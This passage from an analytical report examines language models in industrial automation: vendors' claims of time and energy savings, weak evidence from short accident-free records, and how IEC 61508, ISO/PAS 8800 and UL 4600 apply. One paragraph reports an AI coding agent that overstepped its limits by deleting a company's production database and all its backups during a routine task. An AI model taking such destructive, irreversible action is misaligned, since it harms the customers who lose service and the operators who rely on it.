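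Some faults may simply not have had time to appear. Take a program that fails only when a low flow coincides with a broken transmitter, and suppose this happens in a given plant about once in ten years. If such events occur at random, the probability that the fault has not yet shown itself after *t* years is

*P* = e^(−*t*/10)

After two years, *P* is 0.82, so about four in five faults of this kind would still be undiscovered. Siemens began selling its code-writing assistant in July 2024, so even its earliest programs can't have been running for much longer than two years.

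A short record without accidents is weak evidence of safety. If *N* plants each run model-written code for a year and none has an accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual accident rate *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, which gives approximately *p* = 3/*N*. With 100 plants, the true rate could be as high as 3% a year. No vendor has published *N*, and the calculation assumes that every accident becomes known.

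### Or the models have had little chance to do harm

The simpler explanation is that most deployments give the model little authority. Engineers review the code, operators read the advice, and in the Yokohama office people set the thermostats by hand. An incident outside industry shows the effect of greater authority. In April 2026 a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the entire production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). This fits both explanations, since the agent had the power to delete everything and customers who lost their service were bound to notice.

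Limiting an agent's authority can also work on physical equipment. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg, 2026) describes an agent that chose measurements in a real chemistry laboratory, within limits set by people. Other software had to authorise and validate any operation that changed the state of the equipment. The agent ranked a set of chemicals in the same order as a conventional analysis and flagged failed experiments, and chemists confirmed its judgements.

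Where models give advice or setpoints, the lack of reported harm is probably due mainly to their low authority. There are few known cases in which a model could change a plant or building by itself, and an operator who follows bad advice has a chance to notice the result. Low authority is a weaker explanation for controller code, which has full control of the machine once an engineer has approved it.

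Under-reporting also probably hides small accidents more often than serious ones. Investigators would look into a fatal explosion, although they might not discover that a model had written the code. A company can easily avoid disclosing a jammed conveyor or an afternoon of lost production, so small failures could already be fairly common.

Mandatory reporting may not close this gap. As *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes, the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents. But a provider may never learn that its model's output ended up in a machine builder's PLC.

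## How well supported are the vendors' claims?

Vendors rarely publish failures, but they publish many figures for the time or energy their products save. Most of these figures lack the detail an outsider would need to check them. The table lists the main ones, including energy savings reported in R-Zero's *As AI strains the grid, buildings are cutting HVAC energy*. R-Zero's product adjusts a building's ventilation to the number of people inside.

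| Who claims what | What the figure describes | Baseline | Who produced it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, April 2026: 2 to 5 times faster, "up to 80 percent" higher quality | Engineering workflows with Eigen | Manual work | Siemens | Method, number of tasks, definition of quality |
| Siemens, November 2026: about 20–60% less time | Initial estimate for selected PCS 7 tasks | Not specified | Siemens | Measured times |
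| Tu and colleagues at Midea and KUKA: 45% less PLC development time | Average from reports on internal projects | Work without the agent | The two companies | Number of projects, spread, comparison group |
| Koziolek and colleagues at ABB: 94–96% less labour | Calculation for one section of a plant | Estimated manual time | ABB | Engineers timed at work |
| Honeywell and Borouge: "industry-first" autonomous operations | Proof of concept at one complex | None | The two companies | Results, and how much the AI did alone |
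| R-Zero: 20–40% less HVAC energy | Range across customers; 30% at one hospital system | At the hospital, fixed ventilation | R-Zero | Number of sites, names, dates |
| Schneider Electric, via Facilities Dive: 5% less energy on average, 15% at most | Trial at four Canadian sites | Room controllers without AI | Schneider | Summer results, an outside check |

Only the Siemens, KUKA and ABB claims clearly concern language models. R-Zero and Schneider do not describe their products as language models, and Honeywell has not said whether the Borouge trial used the language model in Experion Cognition.

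### Siemens's figures lose their "up to"

At the April launch of its Eigen agent, Siemens also claimed 50% greater engineering efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about speed. Work that goes two to five times faster takes 50% to 80% less time, but if efficiency means output per hour, a 50% gain cuts the time by only 33% (1 − 1/1.5). Both claims could be true if the speed figure describes single tasks and the efficiency figure describes engineering as a whole, but Siemens did not explain how it arrived at either.

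The quality claim is even vaguer. An 80% improvement could mean raising the share of correct programs from 50% to 90%, or from 5% to 9%. The size of the improvement also depends on how quality is measured. In tests by Kersting and colleagues, a small local model that could look up manuals produced code that compiled 86% of the time, against 73% for GPT-4.1 with the same kind of lookup, but users preferred GPT-4.1.

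Siemens's wording became bolder after the launch. When it announced two new functions that summer, Siemens listed the figures as "measurable gains" and dropped the "up to" from the 80%. It also described "more than 100 companies in 19 countries" as using Eigen, but the same number had piloted it before the launch, so the count may not include any new customers. Its claim to be first shifted similarly. One version of Siemens's launch text put Eigen "among the first" products of its kind, while the chief executive, Roland Busch, called it "the first true AI colleague for automation engineers", according to Manufacturing Digital's *How Siemens Deployed One of the First Industrial AI Agents*.

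The November estimate for process plants is much more careful. Siemens calls the 20–60% saving a "potential" for specific tasks and warns that the actual figure depends on the project's complexity and scope, the engineers' experience with PCS 7 and the degree of standardisation. A plant with one tested template for all its pumps would presumably save more than one where every pump has its own logic. Siemens requires engineers to review the results but does not say whether the estimate includes the time this takes.

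### KUKA's 45% and ABB's 95%

KUKA's 45% figure at least describes finished work. Tu and colleagues put PLC programming and debugging at about one person-month for a typical custom project, so a 45% cut would save roughly nine of 20 working days. But it is hard to know how long the same project would have taken without the agent. Custom projects differ, and an easy one that finishes early can make the agent look effective. The abstract describes the 45% as a gain in "efficiency", which could mean output per hour. In that case the time saved would be 1 − 1/1.45 = 31%. The body of the paper refers to a reduction in development time, which is probably the intended meaning.

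ABB's 94–96% is an estimate from start to finish, but Koziolek and colleagues set out every assumption, so anyone can redo the calculation:

1. They estimated how long an engineer needs to check a diagram, for example by allowing one minute per connection. The median was 42.8 minutes per section.
2. They assumed that drawing the diagram by hand takes two to three times as long, or 85.6 to 128.4 minutes.
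3. They allowed five minutes of human work to correct syntax errors in a generated diagram.
4. The saving is then 1 − 5/85.6 = 94.2% at the low end and 1 − 5/128.4 = 96.1% at the high end.

This leaves out the 42.8 minutes of checking, because a diagram needs checking whoever draws it. That is reasonable for the cost of drawing, but a customer pays for a diagram that somebody has both drawn and checked. With the checking time added to both sides, the saving is

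1 − (5 + 42.8)/(85.6 + 42.8) = 63%

at the low end and 72% at the high end. If a generated diagram took twice as long to check as a colleague's, the range would fall to 29–47%. These are still large savings.

Other researchers have repeated the figure with less caution. Koziolek and colleagues write in their introduction that the tool is "potentially saving" this much time, although their abstract is already less guarded. Kersting and colleagues describe the tool as "achieving 94-96% labor savings". Kersting and Benndorf call the saving a reduction in "engineering effort", which a reader could easily take to mean effort across the whole project.

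### From a faster task to a shorter project

Suppose that coding takes up 30% of the hours in an automation project. The 30% is an assumption, chosen only for illustration. If a tool cuts coding time by 45%, the project shortens by

0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5%

before any extra review and testing. A project of 1,000 hours would take 865. If the engineers spent another 50 hours reviewing and testing the generated code, it would take 915 hours and the saving would be 8.5%. More than 135 extra hours would wipe out the gain. Even a tool that wrote perfect code instantly could save no more than 30%.

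The result depends heavily on how much working time goes to coding, and the available figures come from ordinary software development. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study of 484 Microsoft developers who spent 11% of their working week coding, and another source that puts the share above 60% if debugging and related work are included. The same 45% cut would save 5% of working time in the first case and at least 27% in the second. The broader definition is closer to KUKA's, which includes debugging. But automation engineers also check wiring and commission machines on site, so their share could be quite different.

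Fewer hours of work do not necessarily mean an earlier start-up either. If the project is waiting for a pump to arrive, finishing the code two weeks early does not change the start-up date.

### "Industry-first" at Borouge

In June 2025, before the proof of concept had been carried out, Honeywell (2025) announced that its work with Borouge would lead to the first petrochemical control room that relies on AI and is designed to run in real time at full scale. A year later Honeywell described the result as "industry-first AI autonomous operations", and Jim Masso, the head of its process automation business, said that the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". In the same announcement, Honeywell claimed only "potential" for a significant increase in efficiency based on the proof of concept, and Borouge plans further demonstrations before it decides how widely to use the technology.

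Honeywell's claim to a first depends on the definition, because Yokogawa's reinforcement learning controller had already run a distillation column in 2022. A control room covers far more than one column, so the claim could still be right, depending on how much of the room the AI ran. Even then, being first would not show that the system works well. Useful figures would include how many actions the AI took without approval, how often operators reversed them and how long it ran without help. Neither company has published these.

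Honeywell Technologies, the company left after Honeywell's breakup, has made a comparable claim about buildings. Its Forge Cognition platform can "autonomously coordinate actions" and help improve energy efficiency, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026). The article gives no figure for the improvement. A pilot at Nvidia's Voyager campus was still under way in October 2026. *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's chief technology officer was more cautious and said humans will run the platform for now.

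### Energy savings in buildings

R-Zero's strongest evidence comes from one children's hospital system, where it reports a 30% reduction in HVAC energy use. It used IPMVP, a standard protocol for estimating a baseline, meaning what a building would have consumed without the change. R-Zero ties its fees to savings verified against utility bills, which gives customers a reason to check the numbers, but the company also earns more if the baseline is high. The hospital's ventilation had previously run at fixed levels regardless of occupancy, so a simple timer might have achieved part of the saving.

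The 30% saving also applies only to HVAC energy. R-Zero estimates that HVAC often accounts for around 40% of a large building's energy use, so the whole building would save about 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%.

Schneider's 5% is lower than this, but it comes from a better comparison, because the baseline was room controllers without the AI. The trial ran from mid-November to late January, and three of the four sites were Schneider's own offices. Facilities Dive reports that the controllers met their temperature and comfort targets more than 85% of the time and that very few people switched the AI off. To its credit, Schneider published the average and said the 15% applied to "specific operating conditions". It has separately claimed savings of up to 35%, but for a controller that manages lighting and blinds as well as HVAC, so that figure does not measure the effect of the AI.

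A much higher figure, in the headline of Quantum Zeitgeist's *Smart Buildings Achieve 86% Energy Savings with AI Agents and LLM Technology*, is wrong. As the article's text correctly states, 86% is the accuracy with which He and Jazizadeh's home-energy agent controlled devices. The test used only simulated devices, so it could not have reduced any home's energy consumption.

The accuracy figures can overstate how often answers were fully correct, because He and Jazizadeh gave half marks for partly correct answers. Of the 80 answers about costs, 21 were correct, 37 partly correct and 22 wrong. They report an accuracy of 49%, which is (21 + 0.5 × 37)/80, but only 26% of the answers were fully correct.

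### Independent evidence and a better trial

There is little independent evidence about automation engineers. Kersting and colleagues summarise an industry study by Brehme and colleagues, which found that most industrial systems that let a language model look up documents were still prototypes. Data protection was the greatest concern, at 8.9 out of 10, followed by quality at 8.7 and security at 8.5. These scores help to explain why companies hesitate, but they don't measure hours saved, and the study covered industry in general rather than PLC engineers.

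There seems to be no published controlled trial of how much time language models save automation engineers. Kersting and Benndorf note that the commercial assistants "lack controlled evaluation datasets". They add that research on chat assistants for PLC work has not yet measured how many exchanges a task takes, why engineers have to correct the code, or how much mental effort the work demands. They are still planning their own quantitative evaluation.

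Two studies from neighbouring fields come closer. *Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested a language model on writing control modules for buildings. It reports an 83% success rate and a 40–60% cut in development time, to 4–6 hours per module. But the manual times were estimates. One expert put a comparable module at 6–8 hours and another at 8–12, so the saving depends heavily on whose estimate is used. Comparing midpoints gives a saving of 29% with the first estimate and 50% with the second.

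*LLM-Powered Workflow Optimization for Multidisciplinary Software Development* (2026) describes a better comparison, which measured accuracy as well as time. Human engineers took over steps from an automated system for car software. Each software interface took the automated version under seven minutes and the manual version about five hours. However, the score for correct matches between vehicle signals and software properties rose from 93.7% to 97.2% when engineers did the matching with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, because they could resolve ambiguous cases.

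A convincing trial for PLC code would randomly assign similar tasks to engineers with and without the tool. Researchers would time the work, including prompting, review and repairs, until the code passed the same acceptance tests, which neither the model nor the engineers had seen. They would then count the faults that appeared during commissioning and the first year of operation. They would also report results separately for experienced and new engineers, since Siemens expects experience to affect the saving.

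Such a trial can be small if it tests single tasks rather than whole projects. A common rule of thumb puts the number needed in each group at *n* = 16(σ/δ)², where δ is the difference to detect and σ is the normal spread in completion times. If σ is 40% of the average time, which is only a guess, detecting a 45% saving on single tasks would take about 13 tasks per group, or 26 in all, which any large vendor could run. Detecting the 13.5% saving on whole projects would take about 140 projects per group, which few companies could manage.

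## What does IEC 61508 require, and can a language model meet it?

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. More specialised standards, such as IEC 61511 for process plants, are based on it. IEC 61508 could apply to a language model that runs inside a safety function, such as the one that shuts off an overheating boiler, or that writes the code for one. There is no established way for a model running inside the function to meet the standard. Using a model to write the code is much more likely to meet it, because people and other tools can check the code before anyone's safety depends on it.

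### From a hazard to a SIL

The second edition, from 2010, is still in force, and a third is nearly finished. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the new Part 1, describes a lifecycle that runs from the first concept to decommissioning. For the boiler, with figures invented for illustration, the main steps are:

1. Engineers look for hazards and estimate the risk. Ordinary control lets the boiler overheat once in ten years, and the owner will accept a burst at most once in 50,000 years.
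2. They divide the work of reducing the risk. A mechanical relief valve fails one time in 20, and an electronic shut-off has to do the rest. If *p* is the probability that the shut-off fails when needed, then 0.1 × 0.05 × *p* must be at most 0.00002 a year, so *p* can be at most 0.004.
3. They read the safety integrity level (SIL) from a table. A probability of 0.004 falls within SIL 2.
4. They build the hardware and software by methods suited to that level.
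5. They test the installed system, maintain it, and return to the analysis whenever somebody wants to change it.

The calculation in step 2 assumes that the valve and the shut-off fail independently. IEC 61508 does not prescribe a SIL for any particular function, so the required SIL can differ between similar boilers. The owner of a similar boiler without a relief valve would need *p* ≤ 0.0002, which is SIL 3.

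| SIL | Low demand: average probability of a dangerous failure when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Low demand means the function has to act no more than once a year, as with the boiler. A function that limits a robot's speed works all day, so its target is a failure rate per hour. IEC accepts no claim better than the bottom of the SIL 4 range for a single system, because it considers this the best that complex electronics can currently achieve.

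### Worn relays and wrong designs

The shut-off can fail because a part wears out. If its sensor and relay develop hidden dangerous faults at a rate λ, and a technician tests them every *T* hours, the average probability that they fail when needed is about λ*T*/2. With one fault per million hours and a yearly test, that is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760/2 = 0.0044, slightly over the limit of 0.004. Testing twice a year lowers it to 0.0022.

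No such formula works for a design mistake, which IEC 61508 calls a systematic fault. The overflow in Dantas and colleagues' tank alarm, for example, happens on every board of that type whenever the tank reaches the same level. A second, identical controller would fail the same way, and regular testing of the relay would not reveal the problem.

In the draft of Part 3, which covers software, IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". But the standard allows a developer to claim the target failure probability, such as 0.004, after meeting all the requirements for avoiding and controlling design faults. These include written safety requirements, a documented architecture, coding rules, tests of each module and of the modules together, and retesting after changes. The requirements get stricter as the SIL rises. A SIL 2 claim for software is therefore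 mostly a claim about how people developed the software. Accepting these practices as grounds for claiming the target is a convention based on industrial experience, and nobody can calculate a program's failure probability from its coding rules.

### Three million hours without a failure

Why not just run the software and count the failures? EL-Sayed works at UL Solutions, a company that tests and certifies products. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, works through the arithmetic for a target of one dangerous failure per million hours. If a program fails at exactly that rate, the probability that it fails at least once in *t* hours is

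*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/1,000,000)

A long run without failures is convincing only if a program that fails on average once per million hours would very probably have failed by then. For 95% confidence (*P* = 0.95), *t* = −ln(0.05) × 1,000,000, or about three million hours, which is 342 years of continuous running. For 99% confidence, it is 4.6 million hours. A single failure during the run would raise the 95% requirement from 3.0 to 4.7 million hours, even if the failure was bad luck.

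EL-Sayed uses this target for SIL 1, although it is at the demanding end of that range. Reaching the least demanding end of SIL 1 takes 300,000 hours, and reaching SIL 4 takes 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years.

A large fleet can shorten the wait. A thousand identical machines accumulate three million hours in 125 days, provided that they all run the same version in similar conditions and someone notices every dangerous failure. The count restarts if the supplier replaces the language model or an engineer rewrites the prompt in that time.

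A low-demand function would take much less testing. To show that the boiler's shut-off fails on fewer than 0.4% of demands, a tester needs about 3/0.004 = 750 demands without a failure. A language model that takes 19 seconds per response could get through 750 simulated emergencies in four hours. But the calculation holds only if those emergencies are a random sample of the ones the boiler will have, including frozen sensors, contradictory readings and any other inputs the model receives. Boilers rarely overheat, so the tester has to invent most of the cases, and the model's failure rate on invented cases may differ from its rate in real emergencies.

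### Why the usual development evidence is missing

That leaves evidence about development, and here a language model fits badly. In January 2024 the two international standards bodies published a technical report, TR 5469, on AI in safety systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) explains that data, more than a specification, determines what a machine-learning system does. Its list of difficulties includes the lack of a specification in advance, behaviour that developers cannot separate into parts, limited test coverage, unpredictability and drift. For the boiler, they affect the usual evidence as follows:

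| Evidence | Conventional shut-off program | Language model doing the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a requirement to the code | "Stop at 95 °C" leads to one line | Nobody can point to the part of the model that contains the rule |
| Testing modules separately | The temperature check runs on its own | The network has no modules with their own specifications |
| Test coverage | Tests can execute every line and branch | One prompt may use much of the network and still test only one case |
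| Retesting after a change | Engineers can work out which parts it affects | Further training to fix one answer may alter others |

Turning off the randomness in the model's choice of words makes tests easier to repeat, but a wrong answer that appears every time is still a systematic fault. Running a fixed version on the plant's own computer helps more, because nobody can then change the model without the owner's knowledge. The boiler maker still has no record of how another company chose the training data, or of which rare but dangerous conditions are missing from it. ISO/IEC warns that training on common cases can steer a model away from rare but real ones, which would be a serious defect in a function that exists for rare events.

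Random hardware failures are less of an obstacle. IEC's draft allows developers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs any kind of AI. But a graphics processor that meets its SIL 2 target could still correctly execute a model that leaves the burner on.

### Classes of technology and levels of use

ISO/IEC sorts AI in safety-related systems along two scales. The technology class describes whether known methods can produce the necessary evidence:

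- Class I covers AI that developers can build and review with existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but additional methods can still show that it has the required properties.
- Class III covers AI for which no known set of methods can do this.

The required properties depend on the application, so the same technology can fall into different classes in different uses. A small neural network that estimates a temperature from three sensors might reach class II, because a developer can limit its inputs and test it densely across the permitted range. A general-purpose language model that reads measurements, alarm texts and operators' notes before deciding on a shutdown almost certainly belongs in class III. A narrower design, with a fixed local model, numerical inputs and only two possible answers, would be easier to justify as class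 II, but it would remove most of the reasons for using a language model.

The usage level describes what the AI does. These boiler examples are hypothetical, and the difference between B1 and B2 is open to interpretation.

| Level | Position of the AI | Example with the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make automatic decisions | The model decides whether the burner stops |
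| A2 | In the safety-related system, but without automatic decisions | The model looks for signs that the sensor is failing |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | The model drafts the program that stops the burner |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | The model drafts a warning for the operator, who decides |
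| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The model chooses heating setpoints, and poor ones make the boiler overheat |
| D | Outside the safety function and reliably separated from it | The model answers questions on an unconnected computer |

Level C is easy to overlook, and it includes the supervisors and direct controllers described earlier. Suppose a model's setpoints make the boiler overheat once a year instead of once in ten years. The shut-off then has to satisfy 1 × 0.05 × *p* ≤ 0.00002, so *p* must fall from 0.004 to 0.0004. This raises the required level from SIL 2 to SIL 3, even though the shut-off itself is unchanged. Under the 2010 edition, unless the control system itself meets the standard's requirements, the owner may not assume a rate lower than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or roughly one in 11 years. The owner also needs data to support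 the assumed rate, and such data hardly exist for a language model that chooses setpoints.

A model at level C can also reduce risk. It might monitor the boiler and request an early shutdown, while the conventional relay still acts at 95 °C even if the model misses a problem. The designer must ensure that the model can only add a shutdown and never block one, and cannot count the model towards the SIL. A false alarm would then interrupt the heating without making the boiler less safe. TR 5469 describes arrangements of this general kind, in which a conventional function keeps an AI system within safe limits, and they are the most practical way to use a language model near a hazardous process.

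### What the third edition does with classes I, II and III

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force, contains little about AI. A table of software techniques in Part 3 lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. TR 5469 adds some information, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements that a product could meet.

The 2025 drafts of the third edition introduce the three classes but are inconsistent about which ones the standard covers. The draft of Part 1 applies to class I, and to class II in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not list class III. According to its scope, the draft of Part 3 applies to all three classes.

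This wording is probably a drafting error. Read literally, it would make the software part cover exactly the technology that the general part leaves out, and there would be no reason to list class I separately if all three classes were treated the same. An earlier "does not" may have been lost. The drafts also give different clause numbers for the class definitions. Part 1 cites clause 3.2.17 for the last class, but in IEC's draft of Part 4, which contains the definitions, that clause defines a term about checking a tool's output.

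Whether the Part 3 draft covers class III makes little practical difference. According to its foreword, the draft's material on AI is limited to references to outside guidance. It has no special methods for class III, so the ordinary software requirements would still apply, and a language model cannot satisfy them.

IEC may have corrected the wording since. It registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1, 3 and 4 closed on 13 November. After the vote, IEC's catalogue still listed the new edition of Part 3 as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, although the page is out of date about the earlier stages. So in December 2026, a product still has to comply with the 2010 edition.

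TS 22440 is further behind. Specialists in AI and functional safety are writing it together. According to ISO/IEC's proposal, the second part will give guidance on AI inside safety functions, conventional protection around AI, and AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. The third part contains examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of that part on 11 April 2026, so the complete series was probably still unfinished at the end of 2026. A company that believes its model is in class II would have to follow two documents, one awaiting publication and the other at least partly a draft.

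### When the model writes the safety code

A model that drafts the boiler's shut-off program is not present when the boiler overheats. In the standard's terms it is an off-line support tool, like a compiler. The 2010 edition sorts such tools by the harm that their errors can do, as EL-Sayed explains:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can contribute to the running program, directly or indirectly. A plain text editor is an example.
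- T2 tools test or check the design or the code. An error can hide a defect but cannot create one.
- T3 tools produce output that can contribute to the running program, as a compiler does.

A language model can fall into any of these classes. It is T3 when it writes Structured Text, and T2 when it writes tests or reviews code. Looking up a manual page may be T1, although an engineer could still carry a wrong answer into the program. Drafting requirements is harder to classify. EL-Sayed gives a requirements tool that generates no code as an example of T1, but if a model writes "below 95 °C" where the engineer meant "above", the mistake passes into both the code and the tests.

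EL-Sayed criticises the 2010 edition for requiring no qualification or risk analysis of T1 tools, even where their errors could affect safety indirectly. He also objects that the requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not increase with the SIL, and he finds little guidance in Part 3 on which combination of tools and techniques would be enough. Two assessors could therefore reasonably reach different conclusions about the same coding assistant.

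For a T3 tool, the developer needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation, and must qualify each new version. A compiler's specification is the definition of the programming language, and years of use can expose the compiler's faults. EL-Sayed's slides show a developer justifying a well-known C compiler by its successful use on many projects. A language model's documentation describes the model's purpose but cannot define the correct output for every request. Users may also move to a new version before they have much experience with the old one.

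The 2010 edition also allows for cases where evidence about a T3 tool is missing, if the developer uses effective measures to control the failures that the tool's faults would cause in the finished system. With a language model, those measures would focus on its output rather than the model itself. Structured Text suits this approach because an engineer can read it, whereas reading a compiler's machine code is rarely practical. If the engineer treats the model's draft as unverified and puts it through every review and test that handwritten code would need, one can reasonably argue that the model needs no separate qualification.

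### How far checking can replace qualification

The new Annex H makes this trade-off explicit. EL-Sayed presented an earlier draft of it in November 2024, and the 2025 draft kept the same four elements. The tool's impact class runs from TIC1 (negligible impact compared with human errors) through TIC2 (can miss errors) to TIC3 (can introduce errors). A second scale, from 1 to 4, gives the impact on functional safety and broadly corresponds to the SIL. The detection level describes where the user would catch the tool's errors: on its direct input or output (TD1), on data derived from them (TD2), or by neither of these means (TD3). Together they determine how much confidence in the tool the user has to demonstrate, on a scale called TUS. For a tool that can introduce errors, the minimum levels in the 2024 version were:

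| Impact on functional safety | Errors caught on direct input or output (TD1) | Errors caught on derived data (TD2) | Neither (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | TUS 1 | TUS 1 |
| 2 | None | TUS 1 | TUS 2 |
| 3 | TUS 1 | TUS 2 | TUS 3 |
| 4 | TUS 1 | TUS 3 | TUS 4 |

For the boiler's SIL 2 shut-off, a model would need TUS 2 if nobody checked its output, and no qualification if the code itself were thoroughly checked. Even at the highest impact, such checks reduce the requirement from TUS 4 to TUS 1. At TUS 1, the strongest recommendations are for a plan of how the developer will use the tool, a classification of its risks, and user documentation. A company can produce all of these for a language model. At TUS 4, the strongest recommendations also cover the tool's architecture, module design and tests, which a model's user cannot supply.

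Checking can therefore largely replace qualification, provided it catches the errors the tool can make, which is hard to achieve. Suppose one generated program in ten contains a dangerous mistake and the checks catch nine out of ten of these mistakes. One program in a hundred still contains one, so a system built from 20 such programs has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18% chance of containing at least one, if the mistakes are independent. A company would need to know how many of the model's errors its checks catch. It could measure this by planting known faults, which would need to include faults that compile and look sensible.

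The draft of Part 4 defines direct verification as verification that depends on no other software tool. An engineer reading the code provides direct verification, while a compiler, simulator or model checker provides indirect verification. If the final Annex H uses these definitions to separate TD1 from TD2, an automatic loop such as SemaPLC's would count for less than a careful human reading, however many tests it runs. A second language model that reviews the code would also be a tool and would need its own evidence.

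This preference for human reading is debatable, because a person can easily miss a command that is wrong for a single scan, while a simulator comparing every scan would catch it. For code from a language model, it is probably best to have a person compare the program with what the machine is supposed to do and to use conventional tools to find the timing and arithmetic errors that people overlook.

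The checks also have to be independent of the model, because otherwise one misreading can affect both the code and its checks, as with the gripper signal in PLCWorld. The 2010 edition has the developer justify each tool separately, so a shared mistake is easy to miss when the same model writes the code as a T3 tool and checks it as a T2 tool. EL-Sayed mentions that EN 50128, the older railway software standard, accepts a tool's built-in error detection as evidence for the tool, but a language model reviewing its own code would be weak evidence. EN 50128's successor, EN 50716, is the subject of an amendment on AI support tools.

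IEC's catalogue entry for Part 1 of the third edition lists new requirements on the independence of the people who verify and assess a system, and more detailed requirements on their competence. Both are hard to apply to a language model. A model has no qualifications for an assessor to examine, and an engineer who has spent an hour prompting it towards a solution is hardly an independent reviewer of the result.

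A developer can make checking easier by giving the model less freedom. Spec2Control restricts the model mostly to connecting blocks that ABB has already tested. If a safety program were built this way from approved safety blocks, the reviewer would only have to check the connections, limits and logic between the blocks, not the inside of each block. For the boiler, the program might have one temperature input, one comparison with 95 °C and one output to the burner relay. An engineer could verify this in a few minutes, but could draw it about as quickly without a language model.

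## Do ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 cover these systems?

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 mostly do not cover these systems. ISO/PAS 8800 is for AI inside road vehicles, and UL 4600 is for vehicles that operate without a person supervising them. Of the uses described so far, only mobile robots come close to either scope. Both documents are still worth knowing because they cover machine learning in detail, which the current IEC 61508 does not, and anyone may use their methods without claiming to conform.

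### Where each scope ends

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It therefore does not cover a language model that plans the work of robots in a car factory. It also does not cover a model that writes a car's software, since it contains no specific guidance for software tools that use AI.

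A new edition of ISO/PAS 8800 will not change this soon. ISO decided in February 2026 to revise the document and registered two parts of a successor in October. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is meant to set requirements that do not depend on the application, but its scope is still limited to road vehicles.

UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* gives the formal scope of UL 4600 as "vehicles that can operate in an autonomous mode". The publisher's introduction, UL's *Intent and key principles*, is broader and refers to autonomous systems "that move", including mining and farm machines and small drones. A robot arm bolted to the floor moves but is not a vehicle, so it fits the introduction's description but not the formal scope, which is the safer guide. The third edition, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third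 Edition of UL 4600* (2023), added examples for trucks.

| Use of the language model | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts PLC code | Outside | Outside, unless the code is for an autonomous vehicle |
| Advises a control-room operator | Outside | Outside |
| Chooses a building's setpoints | Outside | Outside |
| Plans the work of a fixed robot arm | Outside | Outside the formal scope |
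| Assigns tasks to mobile robots in a warehouse | Outside | Arguably inside, if nobody supervises the robots |

If a shift manager has to watch the robots and step in when something looks wrong, the condition about supervision puts the manager's alertness outside the scope of UL 4600, even though the owner relies on that alertness as a safeguard.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a camera system that must recognise stop signs. The work has four main parts.

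The developers start with safety requirements for the AI element. An analysis of the whole car determines how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. The engineers use this limit to derive a requirement for the detector, which must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The developers then have to give evidence that the data is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the car would drive in Britain but about 52,000 images came from German roads, so the team removed signs that Britain does not use. The team also added synthetic pictures of heavy rain because the data had too few.

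The third part covers what ISO calls functional insufficiencies, where the AI performs badly although nothing has broken. People who did not develop the detector prepare separate test images, including difficult combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog. If the detector meets its requirement only in light fog, its developers have to report this to the engineers responsible for the car, who can add other protection.

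Finally, ISO/PAS 8800 covers work after the sale. The contents list in ISO's preview includes collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and retraining and re-approving the model.

All of this depends on target error rates for the AI, which have to come from outside ISO/PAS 8800. ISO leaves hazard analysis to other vehicle standards, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the assumption that somebody has already turned an acceptable risk for the car into those error rates. The same gap would appear if the document were applied to a warehouse.

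### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is built around a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The top claim rests on smaller claims, and the smallest rest on evidence such as test results. The standard lists topics the argument must address, including risk analysis, data integrity, tool qualification, maintenance and software updates. Each topic has more detailed points called prompt elements, graded from mandatory to recommended, along with common pitfalls. Most prompt elements in the first edition concerned light road vehicles. According to UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), many would suit other autonomous systems, but the first edition was not specifically designed to cover those systems extensively.

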